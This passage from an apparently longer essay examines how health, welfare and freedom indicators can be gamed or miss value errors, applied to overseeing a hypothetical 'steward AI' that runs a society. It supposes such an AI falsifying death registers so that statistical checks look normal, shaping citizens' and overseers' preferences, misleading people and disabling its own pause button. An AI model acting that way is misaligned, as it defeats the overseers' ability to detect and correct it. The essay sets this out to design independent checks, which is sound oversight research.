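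The ratio had been high for years when the Commission began an investigation in 2008. The Commission found that more people had died over three years than it would have expected. Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010) recounts that the investigation also found staff had left patients unwashed, unfed and without their medicines.

The later dispute was about patients whom hospitals recorded as receiving palliative care, which is care for people who are dying. Statisticians expect more of these patients to die, so recording more of them raises expected deaths and lowers the ratio. Suppose a hospital has 125 deaths where statisticians expect 100. It then records 50 more patients as palliative, and their expected risk of death rises from 10% to 60%. Expected deaths rise by 25 and the ratio falls from 125 to 100, although the same 125 people have died.

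HSJ's *Palliative coding surge raises death rate worry* reports an expert's claim that Mid Staffordshire and two nearby trusts had joined a "concerted effort" that removed deaths from their record. Brian Jarman, who devised the mortality ratio, told a public inquiry in 2011 that recorded palliative cases had risen across England since 2007, and that mortality rates had then appeared to fall faster than in comparable countries. The regional health authority would not tell HSJ whether it had encouraged the practice, but said all trusts had been checking the accuracy of their coding. That could be true, since a hospital that had failed to record dying patients as palliative would have had an unfairly high ratio, and correcting its records would lower it.

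How much coding affects mortality ratios is also in dispute. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* describes data in which hospitals that recorded about 2.5 conditions per patient had ratios 15 to 20 points higher than those that recorded about six. Jarman and Dr Foster denied that the effect was significant. But Dr Foster reported in 2009 that mortality ratios had fallen by 7% in a year, and another firm's measure had halved in five years, while the number of deaths in English hospitals had not fallen. Hospitals may have been treating more or sicker patients, but that seems unlikely to explain a fall of half.

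Mohammed, Lilford and colleagues (2013), in *The findings of the Mid-Staffordshire Inquiry*, object to using the ratio to screen for bad hospitals, because inspectors then examine only the hospitals that fail the test. Rumbold and Seaton (2016) discuss press reports of hundreds of "unnecessary deaths" at the trust. A ratio of 125 cannot show that a fifth of the patients who died would have lived with better care, but it did give inspectors a good reason to visit the wards, where their findings did not depend on coding.

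### Report cards for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on the results of heart bypass surgery. They were meant to help patients choose well and to press surgeons to improve, but a surgeon can also improve a record by refusing patients who are likely to die.

Suppose a surgeon has 90 patients with a 2% risk of dying in surgery and ten with a 20% risk. If she operates on all of them, she can expect 3.8 deaths. If she refuses the ten, her death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%. But if four of the ten then die without surgery, the expected deaths among the hundred rise to 5.8. Statisticians can adjust a surgeon's record for how ill her patients are, which weakens the incentive to refuse risky cases, but she can often see risks that the adjustment omits.

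Surgeons' own records could not show whether report cards led them to refuse patients, because refused patients do not appear in those records. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) therefore used national data on elderly patients at risk of needing heart surgery, including those who never had an operation. It found that the report cards did lead doctors and hospitals to select patients. Patients' health got worse overall, especially among the sickest, and their care used more resources.

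Some of the selection was useful. More of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. A surgeon who sends a patient to a better hospital helps her, even if the referral also improves his own record. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the harm outweighed this benefit, at least in the short run. Over a longer period, doctors might adjust better and patients might learn to use the information.

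### Three ways to lower a figure, and how outsiders find them

| Method | Possible examples | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassifying | Recording newborn deaths as stillbirths in Cuba, or more patients as palliative in England | A count that combines the categories |
| Selecting whom to count | Refusing the sickest surgical patients in New York, or pressing Cuban women to end risky pregnancies | Data on everyone who could have been counted |
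| Improving the figure at another cost | Confining pregnant women in Cuba | A measure of what people lost |

China is missing from the table because the totals do not show whether the officials moved deaths to another category, left them out or delayed reporting them until the next year.

Gonzalez and Gilleskie recommend adding late foetal deaths to infant deaths, so that nobody can improve the figure by moving a death from one category to the other. On this measure, Cuba had about 19 deaths per thousand live births in 2004, compared with about 9 in the European countries.

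An analyst can easily look for unusual ratios and bunching below a limit using only published figures. Checking the death register against censuses takes more work but can reveal unregistered deaths. Suppose a country had 100,000 people in their forties at one census and 94,000 in their fifties at the next, ten years later. If the register has only 4,000 deaths for this group, 2,000 people are unaccounted for. They may have emigrated, so the analyst also needs migration figures.

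Excess-death estimates compare all deaths in a period with the number expected from earlier years. If a district usually has 1,000 deaths a year and suddenly has 1,300, it has 300 excess deaths, even if the certificates give old age as the cause. Demographers relied on this method during the Covid-19 pandemic because countries had different rules for attributing a death to the virus. It corrects for false causes of death but cannot detect deaths that officials leave out of the total.

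### The loss of an independent count

Many poor countries have incomplete death registers, so researchers have relied on household surveys. Interviewers for the Demographic and Health Surveys ask women about each child they have had and whether the child is still alive, which lets analysts estimate child mortality without a register. Most countries in the programme repeated the surveys roughly every five years. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* describes them as an independent check on official records.

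The United States had paid for most of the work of the Demographic and Health Surveys programme since 1984, supporting more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries. The US government terminated the programme on 24 February 2025, according to PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025). Jerving's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (2026) reports that the decision ended a $236.8 million contract that was due to run until 2029 and halted more than two dozen surveys in progress.

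The surveys have partly recovered. The DHS Program received a three-year emergency grant from the Gates Foundation in July 2025, and several donors and host countries are paying to complete particular surveys. In 2026, PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* reported six new datasets in six months and 15 surveys under way, but also a narrower programme with funding gaps. Countries that had never depended on American money continued their surveys without interruption.

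The check weakened when one foreign funder changed its mind, without any surveyed government having to falsify anything or turn an interviewer away. The surveys are about five years apart, so a country that misses one may go ten years without an independent estimate. The overseers of a steward AI would be safer if several funders committed their money before the steward took office and none of it passed through the steward's budget.

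### Checks on a steward that keeps the records

A steward AI that ran the registries, hospitals and sensors would control every figure an analyst might compare, so the ratio test would offer little protection. If Cuba's true ratio in 2004 was 1.37, about 820 babies died in their first week. A steward could have recorded some 330 of them as stillborn and still reported a ratio of 3, which is within the European range and would not have looked odd. The reported infant mortality rate would have been about 7.5 instead of 10.1.

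The AI could easily avoid bunching totals just below a limit by reporting them at varying distances below it. Human manipulation leaves patterns partly because many people act separately, and a doctor who changes one death certificate does not know what the national ratio will look like. A single AI could adjust all the records together so that the ratio looked normal. Extra sensors would not help much if the AI processed their signals, because heart monitors, mortuary logs and death certificates would then no longer be independent sources.

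In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised people who design incentives to put themselves in the place of those who will receive them. This is good advice for dealing with safety inspectors, but it is harder to follow with an AI that may think of methods its overseers would not.

Reclassifying deaths by cause or age would not change a count of all deaths. To lower that count, the steward would have to leave deaths out, and overseers could look for the missing ones by making a second list. Suppose the register has 900 infant deaths in a year. Independent interviewers visit a random sample of homes and learn of 100 infant deaths, of which only 75 are in the register. The register seems to include 75% of deaths, so the true number is about 900 / 0.75 = 1,200. This works only if the two lists miss deaths independently. If the interviewers chose homes from the steward's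 own address file, both lists might omit the same families.

With only 10,000 births, such a survey would let overseers tell an infant death rate of 5.8 per thousand from a rate of 10. Interviewers would find about 58 deaths at the lower rate and about 100 at the higher one, and chance would usually keep the higher count between 80 and 120. Overseers could not reliably tell 10 from 9, so a steward that exaggerated only slightly would probably escape notice.

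Preference shaping distorts this kind of interview less than it distorts a satisfaction survey. A mother whom the steward had led to accept her baby's death would still know that the baby died, and probably whether it ever breathed. The steward might persuade her to keep this from strangers, but overseers would at least notice if many families in one district refused to answer.

Organisations outside the steward's control may also keep useful records. A commenter on the Econlib post suggested that Catholic priests in Cuba must know how many baptisms and child funerals they have held. Parish books would cover only some families, but a sharp rise in child funerals would be hard to reconcile with a steady official death rate. Overseers should also store copies of the old registers and censuses abroad before the steward takes office, because excess-death estimates depend on earlier figures that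 the steward could otherwise rewrite.

Even a perfect independent count can detect only false records, not coercion that lowers the real death rate. If a steward confined every pregnant woman to a maternity home and infant deaths fell as a result, the register would be accurate and the interviewers would confirm it.

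## Value errors that leave every indicator unchanged

Whether a value error leaves every indicator unchanged depends on which indicators overseers track. Overseers who tracked only infant deaths would get no warning that a steward AI was confining pregnant women, but they would if they also counted how many people the state had confined.

A silent error is not always self-concealing, because people may resent a loss that no statistician records. The table gives an example of each combination.

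| | People object | People approve |
|---|---|---|
| An indicator gets worse | The steward closes clinics, and the villagers are angry | The steward closes clinics, and the villagers no longer value medicine |
| No indicator changes | The steward forbids people to leave the country, and they want to travel | The steward forbids people to leave the country, and they have lost interest in travel |

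Overseers who listened to complaints as well as watching the indicators would miss only the error in the bottom right corner.

A steward can make four main kinds of error without changing any indicator. It can destroy human goods that are missing from the list, such as self-direction, knowledge of the truth and a sense of meaning. It can harm beings that nobody counts, such as farm animals. It can distribute goods unjustly while the averages stay the same. It can also fail to pursue great goods, leaving life comfortable but far worse than it could have been. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on unmentioned attributes gives one reason to expect such errors, since a steward that optimised hard for the listed goods would tend to use up the others. A steward could also make them through neglect or because it was wrong about what matters.

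### Long and healthy lives in a tank

The philosopher Robert Nozick described an extreme case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Scientists offer to float you in a tank and stimulate your brain, so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your experiences for two years at a time, and while in the tank you think they are real. Nozick thought we would have three reasons to refuse. We want to do certain things, not just feel as if we had done them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the tank would limit us to a reality that people had made.

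Suppose a steward AI moved a whole population into such tanks and took good care of their bodies. On a minimal list of early death, serious disease and hunger, this society might score better than any other in history. Some indicators on the UN expert group's longer list would improve too, since people in the tanks would report high life satisfaction and little loneliness. Employment statistics would still show that nobody went to work. But if the steward instead gave people a flattering and false account of how their society worked, even the employment statistics would not reveal the deception.

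A hedonist would deny that the people in the tanks had lost anything, as long as they enjoyed themselves. Many people's reluctance to enter may also come partly from attachment to the life they know. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that their lives had been a simulation. When he told them nothing about their lives outside it, close to half chose to stay. People who grew up under a steward might likewise prefer the life they knew, so neither their approval nor an outsider's horror would settle whether they were worse off.

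Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia* that the three main accounts of welfare give similar advice today, because money, health and education usually help people on all three. But a society that could design minds might fill the world with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. An objective list theorist could find almost nothing of value in that future, while a hedonist could object that a future of striving and friendship wastes resources that would have produced far more bliss. Health indicators would therefore become less useful to overseers as a steward became able to produce some of the goods that now occur together without the others.

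### Longer lives in zoos

Zoos provide evidence that animals can live longer with less freedom. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*. They measured longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. Zoo animals lived longer in 84% of the species, including all the carnivores.

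Species that are short-lived in the wild gained the most lifespan in zoos, because zoos protect them from predators, rivals and disease. Long-lived species gained less, and female elephants lived longer in the wild. However, the study could include only generations in which every animal had probably died, so its results for long-lived species reflect older zoo practices. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* (2023) found that zoo animals of four marine species now have life expectancies 1.65 to 3.55 times those of wild ones. Before 1990, most of these species lived about as long in zoos as in the wild.

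Longer survival does not always coincide with better welfare by other measures. Tidière and colleagues note that carnivores live longer in zoos but are also more prone to abnormal behaviour there. Zoos also cull some young males in their first year, mostly among ruminants. These deaths do not lower measured longevity because the measure starts at the first birthday. Tidière and colleagues warn against treating their results as an ethical verdict. They ask whether animals born in zoos experience an enclosure as a loss of freedom or as a safe place to live, which survival data cannot show.

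A finer measure can show some of what lifespan does not. In *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (2026), Cristofari, Davis and colleagues found that the median zoo penguin lived about 20.7 years and the median wild one 13.5. They also estimated the biological age of 64 males from chemical marks on their blood DNA. The zoo birds seemed 2.6 to 6.5 years older than wild birds of the same calendar age. All the tested birds were still alive, so the study could not show whether those that aged faster would die sooner.

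The blood test showed that life in a zoo harmed health, but it did not measure other kinds of loss. Wild king penguins swim up to 1,200 kilometres on a single trip for food, and no blood test can show whether a bird that never does so has missed out on something good. The zoo results show that an overseer could not infer from animals' long lives that they are free. They do not prove that captivity makes animals worse off overall, since being eaten in the wild is bad for them too.

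### The heights of enslaved Americans

American slavery shows how an average can make a grave wrong look mild. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that enslaved people's material conditions were better than most historians had thought. In *Height through the millennia*, Collins quotes a journalist's summary of their view, which was that planters fed and housed enslaved people nearly as well as free Northern farmers fed and housed themselves.

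The economist Richard Steckel, a former student of Fogel's, checked this against the heights of enslaved people, since height reflects nutrition and illness during childhood. Traders who shipped enslaved people along the American coast had recorded their heights in cargo manifests, and Steckel collected about 50,000 of these records. The adults were nearly as tall as free white Americans, but the children were very small for their age.

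*Dimensions and Determinants of Early Childhood Health and Mortality Among American Slaves* (Steckel, 1985) compares the average heights with modern height standards and with poor twentieth-century populations. The table gives centiles, so 28 means taller than 28% of modern people of the same age and sex.

| Population | Average child aged 3 | Average adult woman |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved Americans | 0.2 or lower | About 28 |
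| A Maroon population in Suriname | About 6 | 5.5 |
| India | About 2 | 4 |

Adults' heights gave a fair idea of how small the children were in Suriname and India, but not among enslaved Americans. The average enslaved woman was only about 1.3 inches shorter than the modern standard, yet the average enslaved three-year-old was shorter than children in the slums of Lagos. Enslaved girls were still at about the 1st centile for height at age 12 but had reached the 21st by 17.

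Steckel traces the children's poor growth to their mothers' hard work during pregnancy, and to starchy food and poor sanitation soon after birth. Their diet improved when they were old enough to work. *Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the Heights of Children* (Steckel, 1985) uses the heights of young children to estimate that newborns weighed about 5.1 pounds on average, and concludes that earlier estimates of infant mortality were too low. The heights at ages one and two are less reliable, since those children were probably measured lying down and rarely stretched out fully, but the contrast with adults is just as clear at age three.

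Steckel (1986), in *A Peculiar Population*, notes that the debate over the health of American slaves had focused on the typical working adult, although the largest systematic differences in health were between ages. Planters had an economic reason to feed the people whose labour they needed. A steward rewarded for output might have a similar reason to look after workers and neglect everyone else. Adult heights also omit everyone who died in childhood, so the worst-treated children may not have lowered the average.

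The same problem can arise with life expectancy. Suppose 90% of a population live to 80 on average and 10% live to 60, for an overall average of 78. A steward then adds a year to the lives of the majority and takes nine from the minority:

0.9 × 81 + 0.1 × 51 = 78

The overall average is unchanged, even though members of the minority now die 30 years earlier than everyone else. Overseers would notice this if they compared the two groups. But a steward might instead neglect people who had little in common except that it found them hard to govern, and no census would list them as a group.

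Even complete health data would have shown only part of the wrong of slavery. If planters had fed enslaved children well, the children's heights would have looked normal, yet owners would still have sold children away from their parents and whipped people who tried to escape. Enslaved people knew this without statistics, and many said so or ran away. If an AI steward shaped what people wanted, those overseeing it might not have such protests or escapes as evidence.

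### Farm animals and digital minds

A steward might also harm beings that no indicator covers. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year, and that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the improvement in human welfare. Suppose a steward made meat cheaper by crowding animals more tightly. Real incomes would rise and some children would be better fed. Most shoppers might approve even if the steward did not shape their preferences, and the animals could not object in a survey or an election.

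A steward that decides how farm animals live and die governs them in a plain sense, so this can be a value error even if value errors concern only what is good for those the steward governs. If the animals count, overseers could add indicators for them. Researchers already measure animals' stress hormones, diseases and repetitive movements, none of which depends on what shoppers think of farming. Longevity would be a poor indicator, because farmers decide when most farm animals die.

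Digital minds would be harder to cover. If some future AI systems have experiences, people might still treat them as ordinary software and copy, change or delete them at will. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this could be a grave wrong even if the systems enjoyed their work, because it may be wrong to own a being with moral status. They also describe the opposite error of letting digital minds vote. If these minds multiplied quickly, they might soon outvote humans, which would be a great loss if human values have special importance.

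An extra indicator would not solve this problem, because there is no accepted test for whether a program can suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that biased AI advisers could lead people to the convenient view that digital minds are mere tools. A steward is a digital system, so it might encourage either error.

### Great goods that a steward never pursues

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is that a future that goes well by ordinary standards might still achieve only a small part of what was possible. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, science advances and war has ended. Every indicator on the UN group's list could look excellent. But such a society might, for instance, ban its most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs.

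They illustrate the point with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity:

value = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × f₅

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. If all five are 0.9, the value is about 0.59. If four are perfect and the other is 0.1, the value is 0.1, even though the factors average 0.82. If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03 and the best one in a thousand is worth about 0.48. A steward could therefore do very well on four factors that overseers measured and still lose most of the value through a fifth that nobody had thought of.

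The conclusion depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If value were their average, a single bad factor could lower the total by at most a fifth. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, which seem easy to imagine. This would make the model a poor way to judge a steward that caused great suffering.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call one future more than twice as good as another if an even gamble between the better future and human extinction is preferable to the lesser future for certain. By this measure, if a common-sense utopia were worth less than half of the best future, we should prefer a coin toss between the best future and extinction to a guaranteed utopia, a conclusion many people would reject. They admit that their view does not seem obvious, but they think most plausible moral theories support it.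 One of their reasons is that the best experiences may be far better than ordinary happiness. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

If a steward never settled other galaxies, that loss would fall outside the definition of a value error, because the people who would have lived there would not be among those it governed. But a steward could also fail the people it does govern, by never looking for a treatment for ageing or by leaving them content with work far below their abilities. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people might engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be satisfied with mediocre lives. *Better Futures* presents work on improving the future as a complement to preventing catastrophes like human extinction. An alarm based on worsening indicators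 is much better suited to preventing catastrophes, because the indicators don't worsen when people continue to lack something they never had.

### An index of freedom

Overseers could respond by adding freedom to the list, as Nussbaum does with several of her capabilities. In its 1991 *Human Development Report*, UNDP tried to measure freedom with a Human Freedom Index, based on 40 rights and freedoms from a guide by Charles Humana, a British writer on human rights. They included the rights to travel abroad, form independent trade unions, practise any religion and be safe from torture. A country scored one point for each freedom it protected and none for each it violated. Sweden and Denmark came top of the 88 countries with 38 points, and Iraq came bottom with none.

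The scoring was crude, with a country losing one point for censoring books and the same for torturing prisoners. The data described 1985, before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. Many developing countries objected to the index, partly because they thought it reflected Western values and feared that donors would tie aid to the scores. In 1992 UNDP replaced it with a Political Freedom Index but did not publish scores for individual countries, and then stopped trying to measure political freedom with an index.

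Despite its faults, an index of this kind would help a steward's overseers because outsiders scored what each government did, regardless of whether its citizens minded. A steward that closed the border would lose a point even if nobody wanted to travel any more, so the error in the bottom right corner of the first table would show up in the score.

Objective indicators are not fully independent of the preferences an AI shapes, because outside observers rely partly on complaints from victims and local journalists. If people came to see a police search as a friendly visit, observers would receive fewer reports. Formal rights can also survive after people have stopped using them. If the AI persuaded everyone that voting was pointless but kept the polling stations open, the score for voting rights would stay the same.

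### Counting the goals that a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a more general measure, which counts how many different goals a person could achieve if she tried. They intend it as a goal for AI systems, but overseers could also use it as a monitor. The formula is:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if she pursued it. The formula raises each of these probabilities to the power ζ and adds up the results over all the goals she might have. Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1, so that reliable options count for more than gambles, and use ζ = 2 in their experiment. If a person can choose freely among k goals and be sure of achieving whichever she picks, her power is log₂ k bits.

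Suppose a villager could stay on her farm, train as a teacher, move to the city or join a travelling choir.

| Situation | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|
| She is sure to succeed at any of the four | 4 × 1² = 4 | 2 bits |
| The steward closes the road to the city | 3 × 1² = 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Each plan has only an even chance of success | 4 × 0.5² = 1 | 0 bits |
| The steward persuades her to want only the farm | 4 × 1² = 4 | 2 bits |

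The calculation uses goals the villager might have rather than her actual goals, which the AI in the model does not try to guess. If the steward closed the road after the villagers had lost interest in the city, their measured power would still fall. This makes the measure a good check on a steward that removes options nobody wants. But the measure also counts freedoms that a villager no longer wants. In the last row, the steward has therefore changed her life without reducing her measured power, provided that she could still succeed at the other plans if she took them up.

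The measure also limits how far the AI can trade one person's power for another's. In Heitzig and Potham's preferred setting, the AI tries to keep the sum of 1/X across people small, where X is each person's sum in the table. If Ann and Ben each have two sure options, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the AI leaves Ann with a single option, her share alone rises to 1, so the total stays above 1 however many options Ben gains, even though their average power could rise.

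In a small simulation, an AI with this goal learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a simulated human could pass. It did this in all five training runs without knowing where the human wanted to go. This shows that the method can work in a tiny world with one simulated human, but not that it would work for a government.

The measure depends heavily on the AI's own model of people. It has to estimate how often they act from habit, what they expect of one another and how reliably they choose the option that serves their goal. Heitzig and Potham represent this reliability by a number β, and show that an AI deciding how many options to offer would choose about

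k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, an AI that estimated β at 3 would offer about 19 options, while one that estimated it at 1 would offer two. Each would be maximizing people's measured power according to its own model. An AI with a low opinion of its citizens could therefore justify giving them very little choice.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of human behaviour, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in their approach. They also expect that an AI pursuing this goal might sometimes mislead people about one another. For example, villagers might build a bridge only if each wrongly believed that the others were keen, so the lie could increase everyone's measured power. An AI that considered itself very helpful might also disable its own pause button.

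Overseers could avoid relying on the steward's model by testing some freedoms directly. They could send a hundred volunteers to apply for passports, found newspapers or file complaints against the government, and record how many succeeded. The success rate for each goal would estimate V(g) even if hardly anyone else still wanted to pursue it. The steward might recognise the volunteers and treat them unusually well, so they would have to look like ordinary applicants. Overseers would also have to choose which goals to test, since a simple count would treat losing the vote as no worse than losing one festival.

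### Human influence over a society

People can have many personal options and still have no say in where their society is going. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that incomes might grow, crime might fall and public services might improve while people gradually lost their influence over institutions that no longer needed them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Ordinary welfare indicators would look good throughout.

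Kulveit and colleagues propose several kinds of measure:

- For the economy, AI's share of national output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much AI spends without supervision.
- For culture, the share of popular content that humans create, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are.
- For politics, how complex laws have become, how large a role AI plays in courts, policy and security, and whether democratic processes still affect outcomes.

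Most of these indicators can get worse while people approve. If people gladly replaced their friends with chatbots, an indicator of human relationships would still show the change. But a society with a steward AI has already handed over much of its government, so some of the political measures would be at worrying levels from the first day. Overseers would need to watch for further changes, or for the steward's influence in areas that society had not entrusted to it.

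Some of the measures also require difficult judgements. If a minister signs every law the steward drafts, a clerk could record each as a human decision. Kulveit and colleagues note that overseers often lack any outside reference point for judging whether a society still serves its people. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

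Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, develops the cultural measures into an index. Sahoo calls cultural loss "self-concealing" because culture shapes the preferences by which people would judge it. The index combines four scores: how much popular culture humans create, how much of its selection they control, how much of their social time they spend with other humans, and how diverse AI-made culture is. The score for social time is:

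hours with humans / (hours with humans + hours with AI)

Someone who spends three hours a day with people and one with an AI scores 0.75. If the hours are reversed, she scores 0.25, however happy she is with the change. Surveys and device logs could supply the data without any model of what people want, but if the steward kept the logs, overseers would need another source.

Preference shaping can still affect this index through its weights and thresholds. Citizens' assemblies would set both, and Sahoo accepts that a community might legitimately choose more AI in its culture. Any score that fell by more than a set amount within a year would trigger a review. Sahoo argues that this prevents cultural harm from spreading undetected for longer than the review period. But if the threshold were five percentage points, a fall of four points a year would never trigger a review, and after ten years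 the villager's score would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.35. Overseers should therefore also compare each score with one from before the steward took office.

The diversity score has a similar weakness because it divides the diversity of AI-made culture by that of human-made culture. If both fell by half, the score would not change. Sahoo recognises that a shrinking human baseline would require recalibration.

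The four approaches differ in whose judgement they depend on and in how they treat a freedom that people no longer want.

| Measure | Whose judgement it depends on | People stop wanting a freedom but keep it | The steward removes a freedom that nobody wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Freedom Index | Outside observers | No change | The score falls, if the freedom is listed |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure | The AI's model of people, unless overseers build their own | Little or no change | Power falls, if the model is accurate |
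| Kulveit and colleagues' indicators | Whoever decides what counts as human control | Some get worse if people hand more decisions to AI | Some get worse |
| Sahoo's index | Citizens' assemblies, which set the weights | Falls if people spend more time with AI | Changes only if cultural life changes |

### Losses that a longer list would still miss

Overseers could detect some false beliefs by testing people's knowledge. They could ask villagers how many clinics had closed or whether a vaccine worked, and compare the answers with the facts. The results would not depend on how people felt about the facts, and Bob's conspiracy theories would lower his score even if he never acted on them. Such tests work only where the overseers know the truth. They would not reveal a false account of history that everyone, including the people who wrote the questions, had come to accept.

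Self-direction is harder to measure, because every option can remain open to someone who has stopped choosing for herself. If the villager stays on her farm because the steward has planned each day for her, her measured power may still be 2 bits. Falling voter turnout or fewer job changes might be a clue, but people also vote less when they are content and change jobs less when they like their work. Measuring a sense of meaning depends even more on people's own reports, which the steward may have shaped.

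Longer lists of indicators also don't settle whose welfare counts. Heitzig and Potham's measure covers only humans, and they expect that it will be hard to decide who counts as human when an AI governs on a very large scale. A steward could give every citizen more options by taking them from animals or digital minds, and every measure of human freedom would improve.

The hardest losses to detect would be great goods that a steward never pursues, because even a perfect record of the present cannot show what a better steward would have achieved. If different societies had different stewards, overseers could compare the societies, and people in one might learn of a good that their own steward had never offered. This comparison would be unavailable if a single steward governed everyone.

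## Who responds to the alarm and who may change the list

Suppose a steward AI makes an error that lowers life expectancy from 72 years to 69, the registers record the fall accurately, and the overseers publish the figure. People's response still depends on what they want, even though the figure does not. If the steward has led them to prefer short, bold lives, they may understand the fall and think such lives are worth losing three years. They may also vote to replace life expectancy with a measure they now care about more.

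The response to an alarm also depends on the overseers' own attitudes, which the steward could influence. Suppose nine overseers decide by majority whether to open an inquiry, and each independently has an 80% chance of voting for one after a fall this large. They will open it about 98% of the time. If the steward's influence lowers each overseer's chance to 40%, they will open it only 27% of the time. In the earlier example of floors on health and income, the steward had a reason to respect the floors only if overseers acted on more than two thirds of breaches, so at 27% it would have no reason to respect them. Real overseers would not be independent, since the same influence could reach all nine.

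The AI probably would not shape everyone's preferences. Some parents whose children had died would still be angry, and a published death rate would let them show that theirs were not isolated cases. But they would need allies with power, and even without an AI shaping what Swedes wanted, Palme could disband Sweden's Low Income Committee.

### Hanson's betting markets

The closest existing proposal comes from the economist Robin Hanson and concerns culture rather than AI. His blog post *Culture As A Cruel Master* argues that people copy the goals of prestigious associates as well as their methods. A culture can therefore drift towards values that damage it while its members approve. He fears that this drift will end in the collapse of civilisation.

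His remedy builds on futarchy, a form of government that Hanson (2000) proposed in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*. In a futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets choose the policies. Suppose the measure, W, runs from 0 to 1, and someone proposes reopening the village clinics. Traders buy and sell an asset that pays $W if the clinics reopen. If they stay closed, the exchange cancels the trades and refunds everyone. A trader who thinks W will be 0.66 with the clinics open is willing to pay 62 cents, because she expects to gain four cents if they reopen and loses nothing if they don't.

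The price is therefore an estimate of E[W | N], the expected value of W if the new policy N goes ahead. Another market estimates E[W | Q], where Q is the status quo. If the prices settle at 0.62 for N and 0.58 for Q, and the gap lasts long enough to count as clear, the law requires the clinics to reopen.

Hanson adds some safeguards. Markets may not approve a policy that would substantially change how officials define or measure welfare. Agencies must keep publishing figures under old definitions while bets on them remain open. Traders can also veto a policy if they clearly expect it to lower welfare as representatives will define it a year later. This veto is meant to catch mistakes in today's definition, but it could backfire under a steward that shaped preferences. If traders expected representatives to drop health from the measure within a year, the clinics would look like a pure expense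 under the new definition, and traders could block them.

The prices may mislead even if nobody shapes anyone's preferences. *Futarchy Is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* objects that traders estimate what welfare will be if a policy passes, which can differ from the policy's effect on welfare. If a country builds grand monuments only when it is about to become rich, approval of a monument is a sign of wealth, so the price may favour building one even though it wastes money. Hanson recognised a version of this problem, in which officials know more than traders, and thought that giving the markets direct control of decisions would help. The paper argues that the problem would remain even then.

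To counter drift, Hanson's *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* would give a "big (30%?)" weight to a long-term sacred goal that people could not reach if civilisation collapsed. One example is the date when a million people live in space. The rest of the weight would go to ordinary outcomes such as peace, income, respect and leisure. If S is the score for the sacred goal and O the score for everything else, then:

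W = 0.3S + 0.7O

A policy that lowers O would pass only if it raised S by more than 0.7/0.3 (about 2.3) times the drop in O. Hanson hopes people would proudly make sacrifices for a sacred goal that they would refuse to make for a mundane one.

They might not choose such a goal. Hanson's *Seek What Outcomes Via Futarchy?* reports informal polls in which the space goal ranked 18th of 32 possible outcomes and protecting freedoms ranked first. Response rates were low, and people who answer an economist's social media polls do not represent any nation. But Hanson concluded that values would have to shift a great deal before futarchy had even a chance of stopping drift. A society that has not yet appointed a steward is in a better position, because it can choose its list before the steward has influenced anyone.

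### Simple measures that stay fixed and rich ones that drift

Hanson sees a dilemma in choosing the measure. A government tied for centuries to a simple measure such as population, energy use or GDP would probably avoid drift. But many people would object that it got too many trade-offs wrong, because they care about other things too. A government tied to a complex statement of current values, updated every few years, would probably drift along with those values. Hanson would like a fixed statement that people would keep accepting as a rough description of what they want, but finds it very hard to see what that could be.

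The dilemma is less severe for an alarm than for a futarchy. With the wrong trade-offs, a futarchy would pass bad laws, while an alarm would trigger some unnecessary inquiries and fail to trigger some necessary ones. Overseers could therefore keep the minimal list of early death, serious disease and hunger fixed for decades.

People also have a reason to corrupt an official measure, and a stronger one if laws depend on it. Hanson mentions the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of its nails and made a few enormous ones. He replies that most rich countries have kept corruption in their long-term GDP figures to a tolerable level, and he suggests having several agencies measure the same thing and using the median. With five agencies, a cheat who bribed two could not push the median outside the range of the three honest results.

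The median protects much less against a steward that supplies every agency's data or shapes the people who make the judgements. For example, Hanson would let independent commissions rank the beauty of city centres. If the steward had changed everyone's taste in buildings, all the commissions would make the same mistake, and the median of their rankings would be wrong too. Simple measures have another advantage here, because a rich list needs more judgements of this kind.

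### Why anyone should trust the earlier values

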